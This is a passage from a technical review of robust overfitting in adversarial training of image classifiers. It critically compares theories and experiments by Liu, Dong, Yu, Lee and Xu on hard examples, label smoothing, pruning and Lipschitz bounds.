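| 2 | 26% | 8% | 18 points |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 5 | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
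| 6 | 99% | 75% | 24 points |
| 7 | 100% | 92% | 8 points |

The gap peaks at a budget of about 5 and then shrinks, because the first classifier is already wrong almost everywhere while the second's error is still rising. The proof does not cover this because it assumes that r_k g(r_l) exceeds ε for every group, which is true here only for budgets below 2. Liu and colleagues infer that condition from the separability of the training data, but separability does not imply it. When there are more dimensions than examples, a classifier can separate its training examples partly by fitting their noise. The 100 hard examples here lie about √(m/n + r²) = √(48 + 16) = 8 from the learned boundary, so they remain separable up to a budget of about 8.

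The claim therefore holds for small perturbation budgets and can reverse at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the hardest images is already nearly useless at a budget of 8/255, so a larger budget could hardly widen the gap between it and the network trained on easy images.

The linear theory has other limits as an explanation of robust overfitting. The learned direction does not depend on the perturbation budget ε, so adversarial and ordinary training produce the same classifier, and ε matters only when someone attacks it. The theory also compares classifiers trained on different groups, whereas robust overfitting happens within a single run that fits easy images first and hard ones later. In the high-dimensional setting of the error formula, every training example is equally close to the learned boundary, so the hardest examples within a group have no more influence than the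 others.

The theory is also limited by assuming that all groups share the same η, which rules out the main way a hard example could be useful. Under this assumption, easy examples teach the classifier everything that hard ones could, with less noise. This is reasonable for a blurred image of a frog, but a network may need to train on an image of an ostrich to recognise other ostriches.

### A theorem about nonlinear networks

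Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a nonlinear network that fits its perturbed training examples closely. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in the input that produces it. If it is large, a small perturbation may change the output a great deal, so researchers often use the constant as an indicator of vulnerability.

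The analysis assumes two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network whose output lies between those values. The data come from several groups, and within each group any function that changes slowly has nearly the same value for most inputs, a property called isoperimetry. The network's weights lie in a bounded region, and small changes to them have a limited effect on the output. The training examples all come from one group.

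The difficulty of a group is its label variance σ², the average uncertainty about the label once the input is known. C is the mean squared error on the perturbed training examples, and h is the smallest amount by which a well-fitted network's output can both rise and fall around a training example within the perturbation budget. The theorem applies when σ² + h² − C is at least zero, which happens once C is small. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant then exceeds a lower bound that increases with σ² + h² − C.

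The minimum therefore rises as the labels become more uncertain and as the training error falls. In practice it also rises with the budget, because a larger budget allows the output to vary more. In a 2025 presentation, Liu and colleagues interpret each of these three factors as a cause of worse overfitting. The reasoning is that a smooth function is nearly constant across a group, so it cannot reproduce labels that vary unpredictably from one input to the next. A network that fits such labels must change its output sharply between inputs.

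Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to training on all the groups together. Each group sets its own minimum once the network fits it well enough, and the largest minimum applies. Only the easy groups count early in training, but as the network fits the hard groups too, their higher label variance raises the minimum. The theorem makes no prediction when the budget is too large for the network to fit its training data, and Liu and colleagues note that robust overfitting does not occur in that case.

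The theorem defines difficulty as uncertainty about the label, so it applies to ambiguous images and to datasets with many labelling mistakes. But a clear photograph of an ostrich can be hard only because ostriches are rare, even though its label, "bird", is certain. The theorem gives no reason to think that fitting such an image makes a network less robust.

The minimum is also far too low to explain the size of the effect. It is proportional to the square root of nm/b divided by 128, where b is the number of weights. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with roughly 11 million weights, it is less than 0.03 if the formula's other constants are set to 1. And raising the minimum does not necessarily raise the actual constant, which may already be far above it.

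### What the Lipschitz estimates indicate

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound for networks trained on each subset. The values below are in units of 10,000.

| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 5.91 | 6.06 | 14.54 |
| Random 10,000 | 28.98 | 79.96 | 93.63 |
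| Hardest 10,000 | 72.42 | 117.60 | 567.24 |

At 2/255, the bound for the network trained on the hardest images was 12 times the bound for the network trained on the easiest, and at 8/255 it was 39 times. This increase is in the direction the theory predicts. With Euclidean budgets, the hardest images again gave much higher bounds, but the ratio stayed between 18 and 22 without a clear trend.

These upper bounds are probably far above the true values. A bound of 567.24 × 10,000 would let the output change by more than five million times as much as the input. The estimates are therefore useful only for comparing networks, and only if they exceed the true values by similar factors for all the networks. Repeating the calculation 20 times gave almost the same values, but this shows only that the estimation method adds little randomness, not how much the values vary between training runs.

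Liu and colleagues also tracked the bound during training. For a network trained on all of CIFAR-10, the bound started close to the easy-image network's and ended close to the hard-image network's, as the extended theorem suggests. But the bound also rose throughout training on the easiest images, where robust test accuracy did not fall, so a rising bound is not enough to produce robust overfitting.

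Dong and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. They compared adversarially trained networks using several measures of complexity, including one based on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is closely related to the Lipschitz constant. Networks with lower values did not reliably have a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Some networks trained on random labels, and therefore unable to generalise, even had lower values than networks trained on the true labels.

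### Labels that are too confident for perturbed images

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which train the network to be fully confident even on perturbed images near a decision boundary. Suppose an attack turns a picture of a cat into something halfway between a cat and a dog. A sensible output would give each class a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Training on the one-hot label keeps pushing that loss toward zero, and the network can reduce it that far only by bending its decision boundary around this one image.

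A network could do this only if it had enough capacity to memorise unsuitable labels under attack. Dong and colleagues tested for this capacity by replacing every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. With TRADES, a wide network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the randomly labelled training images. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, which are common ways to limit overfitting, did not significantly reduce this ability.

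Plain PGD training failed to converge on the random labels. Dong and colleagues traced this to unstable gradients, because a small change in the weights can change the perturbed images and therefore the direction of the next update. TRADES avoids the problem by learning the clean images first. Plain PGD training also converged when Dong and colleagues started with the loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the loss on perturbed images, so the earlier failure was due to the training method and not a lack of network capacity.

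They also randomised only some of the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels, until the network stopped converging. This shows that memorising wrong labels harms generalisation in adversarial training, but not that the labels in the original dataset have the same effect.

Dong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this hypothesis. First, robust overfitting does not occur with small perturbation budgets, where the perturbed images stay close to the originals and one-hot labels suit them better. Second, separately trained networks largely agree on which images have a high loss under attack, so the difficulty seems to come from the data. However, both observations would also be true if the images were hard for reasons unrelated to their labels.

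The proposed remedy is a more direct test. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each clean image and penalises the network when its output on the perturbed image differs from this average. If the network has never been confident about an image, the penalty discourages it from becoming confident late in training. The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

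| Method | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.7% | 41.8% | 5.9 points |
| Co-teaching | 49.6% | 48.5% | 1.1 points |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% | 1.0 point |

Temporal ensembling removed most of the decline and improved the best checkpoint by almost three points, but clean accuracy at that checkpoint fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. Co-teaching, an older method for data with wrong labels, trains two networks side by side. Each network selects low-loss images for the other to learn from, which excludes the images with the highest loss.

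Dong and colleagues attribute co-teaching's lower robustness to the loss of training data. But the difference is only about one point, so leaving out suspect images worked nearly as well as discouraging confidence on them. Both methods also keep the network from fitting the hardest images closely. The results therefore support the broader claim that fitting such images closely harms robustness, but they don't show that unsuitable labels are the reason.

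### Images with a low loss as the cause

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to the images that the network fits well. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255 and compared the losses of the training images. With small budgets, robust overfitting did not occur and most images had a low loss. With large budgets, a considerable share of the images had a high loss, but a considerable share still had a low one.

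This difference suggests two possible causes. One is the extra high-loss images, since training with small budgets has few of them. The other is the low-loss images, since an attack with a large budget should produce a high loss and has evidently failed on them.

Yu and colleagues tested both possibilities with the budget fixed at 8/255. In one set of runs, they removed images with loss in a chosen high range, starting around pass 100, just before robust accuracy normally declines. Robust overfitting remained significant. In the other set, they removed images with loss in a chosen low range, starting from the beginning of training, and this eliminated robust overfitting.

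Yu and colleagues then divided the low-loss images into those whose loss was already low before the learning rate fell at pass 100 and those whose loss became low only afterwards. The second group caused most of the robust overfitting. The researchers suggest that the attack becomes too weak for some images as the network grows more robust, and that training on these weakened examples eventually does harm.

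Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) raises the loss of low-loss images rather than discarding them, which would reduce the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, it does this for any image with a loss below 1.5, meaning the network gives the correct class a probability above 22% under attack. The network may still misclassify such an image, so a low-loss image is not necessarily easy.

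Yu and colleagues tried two ways to raise the loss. Loss scaling multiplies each low loss by the factor that brings it up to 1.5, which also increases that image's effect on the weight update. Weight perturbation temporarily shifts the network's weights to raise the loss on the low-loss images, then trains on those images from the shifted weights. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are below.

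| Method | PGD, best | PGD, end | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.3% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 42.1% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.9% | 56.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.5% | 57.7% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Loss scaling almost eliminated robust overfitting, but the network was still much less robust to AutoAttack than one from plain training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a sensitivity to rescaled output scores, which Hitaj and colleagues also found in GAIRAT.

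The weight perturbation result is better evidence, because the method improved accuracy under AutoAttack at both checkpoints. It adapts adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the weights to raise the loss of all images. The table compares the adapted version only with plain training, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from targeting low-loss images.

### Whether the explanations can all be right

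The findings of Liu and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues are less contradictory than they look, because Liu's group uses an image's average loss over the whole run, while Yu's group uses its loss at the moment of training. Suppose a cat picture has a loss under attack of 2.5 for the first 100 passes and 0.8 for the last 100. Its average of 1.65 could still place it among the harder images, but after pass 100 it is also a low-loss image, the kind Yu's group found most harmful.

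Their removal test also affects hard images. If training ignores an image whenever its loss is below a threshold, it does not directly push that image's loss much lower. This roughly limits how low the loss of any image can go, including the hard ones that the network starts to fit late in training. Removing low-loss images therefore prevents the close fitting of hard images that Liu and colleagues blame for the fall in robustness.

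The other removal test is harder to reconcile with their account. If the hardest images caused the decline, removing high-loss images around pass 100 should have made the decline much smaller. The decline may have persisted because moderately hard images remained in the training set and the network kept fitting them. Liu and colleagues did find that loss fell quickly late in training for a moderately hard group as well as for the hardest group.

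Co-teaching also leaves out high-loss images, but it greatly reduced the decline. This does not directly conflict with Yu and colleagues' result, because co-teaching leaves those images out throughout training, while Yu and colleagues removed them only from about pass 100. Together, the results suggest that the hardest images are not the only cause, and that the network can lose robustness by fitting any image too closely to generalise from it. Lin and colleagues' tests of HAM are consistent with this, since dropping either the easy or the hard images raised average robust accuracy, apparently at the end of training.

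The label explanation is consistent with this and gives a reason why late fitting would do harm. Images that the network fits late are often close to a decision boundary, where one-hot labels are least appropriate for perturbed images. The explanation also resembles the theorem for nonlinear networks, which defines a hard group as one with uncertain labels. But an image can also take a long time to fit because it is rare, and a one-hot label may still be appropriate for it under attack.

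Researchers could separate the effect of the labels from the effect of close fitting by giving hard images softer labels and training until the network fits those labels as closely as it normally fits one-hot ones. If robust accuracy still fell, close fitting would be the more likely cause, whereas steady accuracy would make the one-hot labels the more likely cause.

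## Removing hard examples or softening their labels

Softening labels and removing hard images can both stop a network from fitting those images closely. Lee and colleagues tried both with a wide network on CIFAR-10. Removing the hardest fifth of the training images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Softening the labels raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. These gains seem to conflict with the MART experiment, where robustness fell sharply when misclassified images were left unperturbed.

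### Pruning the hardest images

Lee and colleagues ranked the images by accumulated 0-1 loss, the share of passes in which the network got an image wrong. They trained with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The paper does not name the attack next to these figures, but elsewhere it gives 51.80% as the unpruned network's accuracy under adaptive auto attack (A³), a strong attack that adapts its starting points and stops attacking images it is unlikely to get misclassified. In a companion experiment that varies the share of images removed, the figures come from the best checkpoint of a 110-pass run, with removal starting at pass 90. The 10,000-image figures probably come from the same setup.

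If so, the network had already trained on the hard images for 90 passes. Removing them mainly affected training after pass 100, when the learning rate falls and a network starts to fit such images closely. The result is therefore evidence that fitting them late in training does harm, but it doesn't show whether the network would do better if it never trained on them.

Robust accuracy rose until about 20% of the images had been removed, then declined. The benefit also depended on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% raised accuracy under A³ by 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255.

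A linear classifier illustrates one reason for this dependence. An image's influence on the weight updates is roughly proportional to one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. Suppose a hard image lies 1 unit from the decision boundary, an easy image lies 4 units from it, and the attack moves each 1 unit closer. The hard image's influence rises from 0.27 to 0.50, while the easy image's rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. Lee and colleagues prove that an attack always widens the gap in influence if the classifier gets the hard image right and the attack budget is smaller than the average of the two distances.

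Removing the hardest 10% also raised accuracy under A³ by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.7 on SVHN. It made no difference on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. On CIFAR-10, it slightly lowered accuracy under ordinary PGD, from 56.44% to 56.18%. GAIRAT showed the opposite pattern, with a gain under PGD that vanished under stronger attacks, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains under A³. But most of these changes are smaller than a point, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

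The hardest images come disproportionately from a few classes, and Lee and colleagues normally ignored class when choosing which images to remove. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% overall raised accuracy under A³ from 54.08% to 54.64%. Removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%, and with three other measures of difficulty, class-balanced removal lowered accuracy slightly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on removing more images from the difficult classes.

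One possible explanation is that the most harmful images are concentrated in those classes, so a balanced selection misses many of them and removes harmless images elsewhere. Another is that the network may perform better overall because losing some accuracy on classes such as cat preserves accuracy on others. Measuring robust accuracy for each class after pruning would help distinguish between these explanations.

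Class balance may also explain why this result differs from that of Liu and colleagues, who found that adding the hardest images to an easier training set improved robustness if training stopped early. The difficulty groups in their subset experiments were balanced by class. They also used a smaller network and left images out from the start of training.

### Leaving images out and shuffling their labels

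Lee and colleagues tested whether the network learns hard images only by memorising them. They trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest, then attacked both on those 5,000. Robust accuracy was up to 100% for the first network and 0% for the second. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified a significant share correctly under attack.

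This shows that the network can fit images that the rest of the dataset doesn't help it classify. The selection helps explain the 0%, because it favours images that the network misclassified in most passes, and a misclassified image counts as a robust error. An accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing means that training on the remaining data biases the network towards other classes for these images.

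In a second test, they trained from the start with random labels on the 5,000 hardest images. The table gives the accuracies at the end of training.

| Hardest 5,000 images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, A³ | Robust accuracy with TRADES, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.82% | 50.25% | 46.07% | 46.69% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 49.32% | 45.67% | 46.15% |
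| Removed | 85.99% | 52.36% | 48.81% | 48.78% |

Replacing the labels lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered robust accuracy under A³ by only 0.4 points. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead, robust accuracy declined steadily during training.

The three rows allow a rough estimate of how much hard images help and how much fitting them hurts. The network fits randomly labelled images even though their labels carry almost no correct information about their class. Removing these images raises robust accuracy by 3.1 points, which estimates the harm from fitting them. Giving them their original labels instead raises it by only 0.4 points, which estimates the benefit of the information in those labels. Both estimates are uncertain because wrong labels may do more damage than difficult correct ones. The data directly show only the net effect, which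 is that robust accuracy is 2.7 points lower when the hard images are kept with their original labels than when they are removed.

Removing hard images helps much more at the end of training than at the best checkpoint, where removing the same share added 0.8 points. Removal therefore probably works mainly by limiting robust overfitting, though it does not eliminate it. The pruned network's final 48.8% is three points below the 51.8% that an unpruned network reached at its best checkpoint, which suggests that stopping early helps more than removing hard images and training to the end.

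### A model in which hard images have no robust feature

Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy in a simplified setting. The setting has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each example has three kinds of feature. A robust feature still points to the correct class after an attack. A non-robust feature points to the correct class until an attack reverses it. A memorisation feature is reliable in the training set but becomes non-robust in new examples.

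The table gives each feature's average value for the class y = +1. For the other class, the signs are reversed. Each feature is a normal variable with standard deviation 1, except that features listed as zero are always zero.

| Feature | Ordinary example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, x₀ | η | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust, x₁ to x_d | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorisation, x_{d+1} | 0 | η | βη |

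The attacker can shift each feature by ε, where βη < ε < η, which is enough to reverse a signal of size βη but not one of size η. Adversarial training therefore gives the non-robust features zero weight. With m ordinary and n hard training examples, it divides the remaining weight between the other two features in the ratio m to n.

The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum plus a constant b, the bias. Its robust accuracy on new ordinary examples is

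$$\frac12\Big[F(\eta-\varepsilon+g)+F(\eta-\varepsilon-g)\Big],\qquad g=\frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

where F(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than a. The number of hard examples appears only in g. As n grows, g moves further from zero and accuracy falls.

If b is zero, g is zero too, and the formula reduces to F(η − ε). The number of hard examples then has no effect, because ordinary examples have no memorisation feature and the weight on that feature multiplies zero. Hard examples reduce the weight on the robust feature, but this changes only the size of the score, not its sign.

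The table shows the size of the effect for η = 2, ε = 1 and 40,000 ordinary examples.

| Hard training examples | Robust accuracy, b = 0 | Robust accuracy, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| 10,000 | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| 40,000 | 84.1% | 78.6% |

The proof assumes a nonzero bias b, but nothing in the model produces one. The optimisation problem for the weights does not include a bias, and the two classes are equally common mirror images, so any bias only lowers accuracy on ordinary examples. Even with a bias of 0.5, making a fifth of the training set hard lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

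The result for new hard examples depends on the assumption about features. When β = 0.25 and b = 0, a classifier trained on no hard examples gives every new hard example a score of zero, so it can only guess and gets 50% right. Training on any number of hard examples gives the memorisation feature some weight. An attack can reverse that feature in new examples, so robust accuracy drops to F(−0.5), or 30.9%.

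Now suppose the feature is as reliable in new hard examples as in the training set. It is then an ordinary robust feature found in only a minority of images, like the shape of an ostrich among photographs of birds. Robust accuracy on new hard examples becomes F(1), or 84.1%, and training on hard examples helps. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that whatever a network learns from hard examples fails on new ones, which is close to the conclusion the theorem is meant to support.

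Lee and colleagues defend the assumption with the leave-out test. They argue that if hard images had robust features, a network trained on the other 45,000 images could classify them under attack. That holds for robust features that the other images share, but not for rare ones. A better test would train networks with and without the hard images and compare their robust accuracy on new images that resemble the hard ones.

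### Softening labels in proportion to difficulty

Pruning requires a cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on the dataset and the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore propose difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which keeps every image but makes the target less confident for harder ones. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the 1 in every image's one-hot label by the same amount and spreads that amount over the other classes.

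DPLS first records each image's accumulated 0-1 loss, usually for 90 of 110 passes. It rescales these losses so that the easiest image has a score s of 0 and the hardest a score of 1. The target probability for the labelled class is then

$$\lambda_i = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. The constant λ is the target for the hardest image, and the main CIFAR-10 experiments set it to 0.5.

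Applied to the four invented images from earlier, and assuming that their losses need no rescaling, the formula gives these targets for ten classes:

| | Frog | Cat like a dog | Ostrich | Ship labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, s | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Target for the labelled class | 0.995 | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.550 |
| Target for each other class | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

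The ostrich's full target is 0.775 for "bird" and 0.025 for each of the other nine classes. Once the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.775 on the perturbed image, training stops pushing that probability up. The mislabelled ship's target still gives "truck" the highest probability, so DPLS weakens the effect of the wrong label without correcting it.

The next table compares DPLS with other treatments in PGD training on CIFAR-10.

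| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, A³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Removing the hardest 10% | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Equal smoothing for all images | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Smaller loss weights for harder images | 86.10% | 53.20% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Equal smoothing used a target of 0.9 for every image, almost the same as the DPLS average of 0.897, which suggests that the benefit comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. Giving those images smaller weights instead achieves over half of the gain but loses more clean accuracy. A smaller weight makes the network fit the same one-hot label more slowly, whereas softening changes the label itself.

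DPLS also raised accuracy under A³ by 2.0 points on CIFAR-100, 1.6 on STL-10 and, with TRADES, 1.1 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it raised accuracy by 23.7 points under PGD but only 6.8 under A³. Lee and colleagues compare this difference to gradient masking, so the SVHN figure under PGD greatly overstates the improvement. On CIFAR-10, DPLS also raised accuracy by 1.0 point under RayS, an attack that needs only the network's predicted class and no gradients.

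Average robust accuracy rose from 36.0% to 39.4% on the five hardest classes and from 67.6% to 68.7% on the five easiest, so the gains did not come from protecting easy classes at the expense of hard ones. The choice of difficulty measure mattered somewhat. Robust accuracy was 54.0% with the accumulated 0-1 loss, 53.4% with EL2N, and 52.9% with consistency scores from ordinary training, all above the baseline. Stronger smoothing with λ = 0.3 raised robust accuracy slightly further, to 54.3%, but lowered clean accuracy by a point, and with λ = 0.1 both were lower.

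Lee and colleagues also offer a theorem that the best target for each example is proportional to the strength of its robust feature, but this does not follow from the problem they solve. In their two-class model, the quantity to minimise is linear in each target, and each target must lie between 0.5 and 1, so the minimum is at one of the ends. The best target is therefore 1 for examples whose robust feature is stronger than their memorisation feature, and 0.5 for the rest. With two classes, a target of 0.5 carries no information about the label and, in this model, has the same effect as removing the example. The theory therefore supports pruning at a threshold, and the case for a gradual scale rests on the experiments.

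In runs of 200 passes, DPLS reached 54.0% accuracy under A³, compared with 52.8% for temporal ensembling, the method that Dong and colleagues used to discourage confident predictions late in training. Averaging the network's weights over training raised DPLS to 55.9%, so softer labels on hard images do not provide all the available improvement.

### Smaller weights and moving targets in fast training

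Liu and colleagues tested two similar remedies in a fast form of adversarial training. The baseline, ATTA, saves each image's perturbation and uses it as the starting point in the next pass, so each pass needs only one PGD step. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 38 passes.

Their first remedy weights each image by the probability that the network assigns to its correct class under attack, so an image with a probability of 0.1 counts one-eighth as much as an image with 0.8. GAIRAT does the opposite, giving more weight to harder images.

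The second remedy keeps a running average t̃ of the network's output probabilities on each perturbed image and mixes it with the one-hot label:

$$t=\beta\,y+(1-\beta)\,\tilde t$$

Here β is the share of the one-hot label and is unrelated to the β in the feature model. Suppose the running average for the ostrich is 0.2 for "bird", 0.4 for "deer" and 0.4 for "horse". With β = 0.5, the target is 0.6 for "bird" and 0.2 for each of the other two. This adaptive target puts the remaining probability on the classes the network confuses with the correct one, whereas DPLS would spread it over all nine other classes.

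| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| ATTA baseline | 44.48% |
| Smaller weights for hard images | 46.15% |
| Adaptive targets | 51.17% |

The adaptive targets matched the strongest fast method in the comparison (51.12%) in about a quarter of the training time. A lower β also gave a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The targets change most for hard images, since the average probability they give the correct class has a correlation of 0.96 with how easy the image is. But they change somewhat for every image, so part of the gain may come from softer labels in general. Equal smoothing did little in the DPLS experiments, but it did not account for which classes the network confuses.

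Adaptive targets transferred to standard PGD training better than the weighting scheme did. When Lee and colleagues ran the published code for both, adaptive targets reached 52.9% under A³, about one point more than plain training. The weighting scheme reached only 25.9% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy, possibly because its weights reinforce themselves. Early in training, images from the classes the network learns first get larger weights, so the network learns those classes still better and neglects the others. The weights that worked for Lee and colleagues came from scores accumulated over many passes, which a brief early lead affects less.

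### Less certain adversarial examples

*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) limits a network's confidence through the perturbed images, whereas softer targets do so through the labels. Zhang, Backes and Zhang compared the best and last checkpoints of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that the last one was much more confident in the correct class on perturbed training images. Its predictions on perturbed test images were more spread out, so the two sets of predictions differed more than at the best checkpoint.

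They measure this confidence by adversarial certainty, which is the variance of the network's raw output scores across the classes for each perturbed image, averaged over all the images. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 1 have a variance of 2, and scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 have a variance of 0.17. The network is much less certain in the second case, although the first class still has the highest score.

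Their method, DAC (decrease adversarial certainty), first shifts the network's weights in the direction that lowers certainty most quickly. It then generates new perturbed images with the shifted weights and trains on those. Zhang and colleagues report that DAC improved robustness with several adversarial training methods and significantly reduced robust overfitting.

Their theorem gives limited support to the idea that lower certainty causes the gain. It considers one weight update of a linear classifier, which becomes less certain about the perturbed images only because the perturbations become larger. The stronger attack could therefore account for the gain instead. The variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter, which lowers the measured certainty without changing any prediction.

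DPLS makes the targets of hard images easier, while DAC makes training images in general harder, including those the network already classifies confidently. Both discourage near-certain predictions on perturbed training images. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that low-loss images contribute to robust overfitting.

### Four treatments of hard images

The main experiments treat hard images in four ways, and each compares its treatment with standard adversarial training.

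| Treatment | Images affected | Network | Attack and checkpoint | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unperturbed (Wang and colleagues) | About 6,500 misclassified | Eight-layer | 20-step PGD, training curves | Large fall |
| Removed (Lee and colleagues) | 10,000 hardest | Wide | A³, apparently best | +1.6 points |
| Randomly relabelled (Lee and colleagues) | 5,000 hardest | Wide | A³, end | −0.4 points |
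| Softened (Lee and colleagues) | All, in proportion to difficulty | Wide | A³, apparently best | +2.2 points |

The first two rows are compatible because leaving an image unperturbed during training is different from removing it. In the first experiment, perturbing an image worked better than leaving it unperturbed. In the second, removing it worked better than perturbing it. Together, these results imply that removal is best and leaving the image unperturbed is worst, although no single experiment has compared all three options.

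The feature model shows why an unperturbed image could be worse than none. Adversarial training gives non-robust features no weight because the attack reverses them in every training example. If a share q of the examples is unperturbed, the average signal of such a feature is

$$q\,\beta\eta+(1-q)(\beta\eta-\varepsilon)=\beta\eta-(1-q)\,\varepsilon$$

This is positive when βη is larger than (1 − q)ε. In the first experiment, q was about 0.13, so a feature with a signal of 0.9ε would lower the training loss. The network would start to use it, even though an attacker can reverse it in every test image. Removing the hard images leaves no unperturbed images, so the feature keeps a weight of zero. The calculation is only an illustration, but it does not depend on whether hard images have robust features.

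Reducing the perturbation is less harmful than omitting it, at least in one method. Liu and colleagues trained for 200 passes with instance-adaptive adversarial training, which adjusts the perturbation budget for each image, and found much less robust overfitting than with a fixed budget. With this method, a hard image can receive stronger perturbations once the network has learned it, unlike the 6,500 images in the first experiment.

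Several differences between the experiments could still explain part of the contrast. Wang and colleagues chose images that a trained network misclassified, while Lee and colleagues chose images that the network got wrong in many training passes. An image that the network learns late could belong to the second group but not the first. Wang and colleagues also used a smaller network, so their 6,500 images may have included many that were only moderately hard.

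The measured effect of pruning also depends on the attack. At the best checkpoint, removing the hardest 10% of images raised accuracy under A³ but not under PGD, the kind of attack Wang and colleagues used, so their test might have shown no benefit from pruning. The timing differs too. The first experiment left images unperturbed throughout training, whereas the pruned network apparently trained on perturbed versions of its hard images for 90 passes before they were removed.

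## From training data to unseen data: rare examples and extra data

When a network learns to resist attacks on a rare training image, it gets better at recognising similar new images but hardly any better at resisting attacks on them. Xu and colleagues found this on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the training images are atypical. They measured robustness on new images that resemble the hard ones, which Lee and colleagues' leave-out test did not do. The result is probably because robustness takes more examples than accuracy does. If so, adding similar images to the training set should help with a rare kind of image much more than giving it extra weight in the loss.

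### Pairing rare training images with similar test images

To find test images that match the atypical training images, Xu and colleagues used the influence of training image i on test image j:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=P\big(f_{\text{with } i}(x'_j)=y'_j\big)-P\big(f_{\text{without } i}(x'_j)=y'_j\big)$$

Here x′ⱼ is the test image and y′ⱼ is its label. Suppose the training set and the test set each have one image of an ostrich. If networks trained with the first image recognise the second 45% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the influence is 0.35. Xu and colleagues counted a test image as atypical if at least one atypical training image had an influence above 0.15 on it. The images in such pairs usually look alike.

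Their typical test set is more selective. It excludes every test image on which any atypical training image had an influence above 0.02, and every image that ordinary networks classified correctly less than 80% of the time. Because of this selection, the remaining images are easy and gain almost nothing from atypical training images.

Like the memorisation values, the influence values come from ordinary training. An adversarially trained network relies on different features, so two ostrich images that form a pair for an ordinary network may not do so for a robust one. Recalculating the pairs would take thousands of adversarial training runs. The pairs still seem to carry over in part, because clean accuracy on the atypical test images rose as adversarially trained networks fitted the atypical training images.

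### Accuracy carries over but robustness does not

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a wide network on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. Both networks eventually classified nearly all the atypical training images correctly without an attack. Under attack, the ResNet-18 got about 80% of them right and the wide network nearly 100%.

On the atypical test images, clean accuracy rose gradually to about 40%. Robust accuracy stayed near 10% from the early passes on, no matter how well the network resisted attacks on the training images. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

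Part of this gap is unavoidable, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which was about 40% on these images. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives a fairer comparison, since the ratio estimates the fraction of correctly classified images that withstand the attack. The next table gives this ratio for two checkpoints of a ResNet-18 that Xu and colleagues trained in a separate run of 160 passes.

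| Test images and checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, most robust checkpoint | 90.6% | 59.0% | 65% |
| Typical, most accurate checkpoint | 88.3% | 51.0% | 58% |
| Atypical, most robust checkpoint | 29.5% | 7.7% | 26% |
| Atypical, most accurate checkpoint | 40.1% | 8.3% | 21% |

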